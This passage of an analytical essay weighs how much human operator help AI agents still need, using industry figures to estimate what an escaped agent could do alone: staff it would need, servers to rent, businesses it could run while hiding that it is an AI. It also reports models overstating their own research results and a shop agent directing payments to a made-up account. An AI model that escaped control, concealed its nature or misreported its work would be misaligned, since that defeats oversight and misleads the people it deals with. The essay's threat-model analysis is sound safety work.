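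Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and reports that some components are becoming automated but humans remain involved. In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark doesn't contradict the 88 percent, because AI can help build its successors while people steer nearly every change.

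In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This is the company's main figure, and it measures work rather than code. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to Claude. A constant bias of this kind would make the 26 percent too high but could hardly explain such rapid growth.

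Outsiders can't easily check how much human help AI agents at Anthropic still need. METR assessed the company's research in October, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Before these changes, in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. Most used Claude often but said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to it.

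OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. An escaped copy of an agent would need such software, but it could use a public program instead of writing its own.

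All these figures measure the help that people gave, which may differ from the help that agents needed. An engineer who is watching may correct a small mistake that the agent would have found a minute later. But people tend to give agents tasks they think the agents can manage, so the figures leave out work that would have needed more help.

OpenAI's data also allow a rough estimate of how many people an escaped group of agents would need if it depended on operators as much as OpenAI's agents do. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every workday of human labor. The 18 agents that could share one H200 server would work around the clock, so the group would need

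(18 × 24 ÷ 8) ÷ 3.1 = 54 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 17 people

This estimate is probably far too high, because OpenAI's researchers also do work unrelated to supervising agents. The ratio is also changing quickly. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. But even a quarter of the estimate would be a staff of four, all of whom would have to keep the agents' secret or not know what they were working for.

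Operators can also slow agents down. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck in software production, now that agents write code so quickly. An escaped agent wouldn't have to wait for reviewers, so it could act faster than it did at the company, but it would also act on mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

### Long projects with little steering

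Agents can already do some very large projects with little human help, especially when a program can check the answer. METR's time horizons are the most direct measure of this, and the longest has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks.

The 27 hours are how long a skilled person would need, not how long an agent worked. Nobody corrects the agents during a task, but METR's staff have already done several of the operators' jobs by choosing the goal, writing the instructions and arranging a way to score the result.

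OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026 it published a solution that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them ran the whole time. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so the agents didn't need mathematicians to confirm it was correct.

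It is less clear whether the agents needed mathematicians for the idea. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the most important information, namely which approach was worth trying. Without it, an agent might have spent its 88 hours on a worse approach.

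The project also needed a great deal of hardware. At 18 agents to an H200 server, which assumes a model with a trillion parameters, 10,000 agents would take 556 servers. At $32 an hour for each server, the cost would be

556 × $32 × 88 ≈ $1.6 million

To match it, an escaped agent would have to rent almost 4,500 chips at once.

Moving a program into another programming language takes fewer agents but is closer to ordinary engineering. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading that many lines in 11 eight-hour days would mean reading about 100 a minute, so Sumner can't have checked the new code in the usual way. Such checking was less necessary because the old program already defined what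 the new one had to do.

The models ran on developers' hardware in all three cases, but the projects relied on developers' staff to different degrees. METR is independent of the AI companies, and its agents received no help from a developer's employees during the tasks. OpenAI's own staff ran the Navier–Stokes project. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and the engineer supervising the work knew the program extremely well. An escaped agent could therefore probably repeat most of METR's tasks on a rented server. If it tried to rewrite an unfamiliar program as large as Bun, it would have nobody to tell it which of the old program's oddities were deliberate.

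### Research without a known answer

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to invent a method for training AI. People had recently invented a good one, which the models had not seen. Epoch AI compared the improvement from each model's method with the improvement from the human one:

share achieved = gain from the agent's method ÷ gain from the human method

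GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

The human method is a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Many researchers look for better training methods, and most of their ideas fail. One human researcher with the same budget might also have achieved well under 100 percent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

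Both models overstated their results when reporting on their own work, which would be a bigger problem for an agent without operators. At a company, a colleague might notice the overstatement and ask for another experiment. An escaped agent might rely on its own report and spend money on a method that barely worked.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who were best placed to judge, rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The result still fits the division of labor in Claude Code, where the model is better at carrying out a plan than at making one. *AI agents can't yet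 do open-ended AI research* argues that tests of research agents mostly miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

METR has started to include tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Part of the reason may be that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

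These failures would matter a great deal if an escaped agent were trying to build better models than its former developer, but hardly at all if it were only trying to earn or steal money.

### Agents that run a business or a project

Research tests don't involve customers, suppliers or people who try to cheat the agent. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are somewhat closer to real client work, but agents have to do them without asking the client anything. An escaped agent that was unsure what a client wanted could send a sketch first, as a human freelancer can, so the index may understate what an agent could do with a cooperative client.

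Other experiments let agents deal with people directly. In AI Village, a project of the organization Sage, agents with their own computers work toward a shared goal while the public watches. In spring 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month, which shows that even early agents could persuade people to give money. But they had two advantages that an agent would lack if it had to hide that it was an AI. Viewers could send them advice, and the donors knew that they were supporting an experiment.

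In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up. An escaped agent that gave customers a made-up account would not get paid until someone told it about the mistake.

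The shop did much better in a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, and it rarely had a losing week. People still had to handle the goods and sometimes get the agent out of awkward situations with customers. Both phases used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of which kinds of help an agent needs than of how a current one would perform.

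In the second phase, Anthropic also tested whether another AI could do an operator's job by giving the shopkeeping agent an AI manager, which was supposed to keep it from giving money away. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A manager built from a similar model may share the agent's weakness for pleasing people, and an escaped agent that used copies of itself as supervisors would run the same risk.

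A fixed procedure helped more. The shopkeeping agent had to look up a product and check its price and delivery date before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. An escaped agent could write such rules into its own scaffold if it knew which mistakes it tended to make, but in the shop, people had noticed the mistakes and written the rule.
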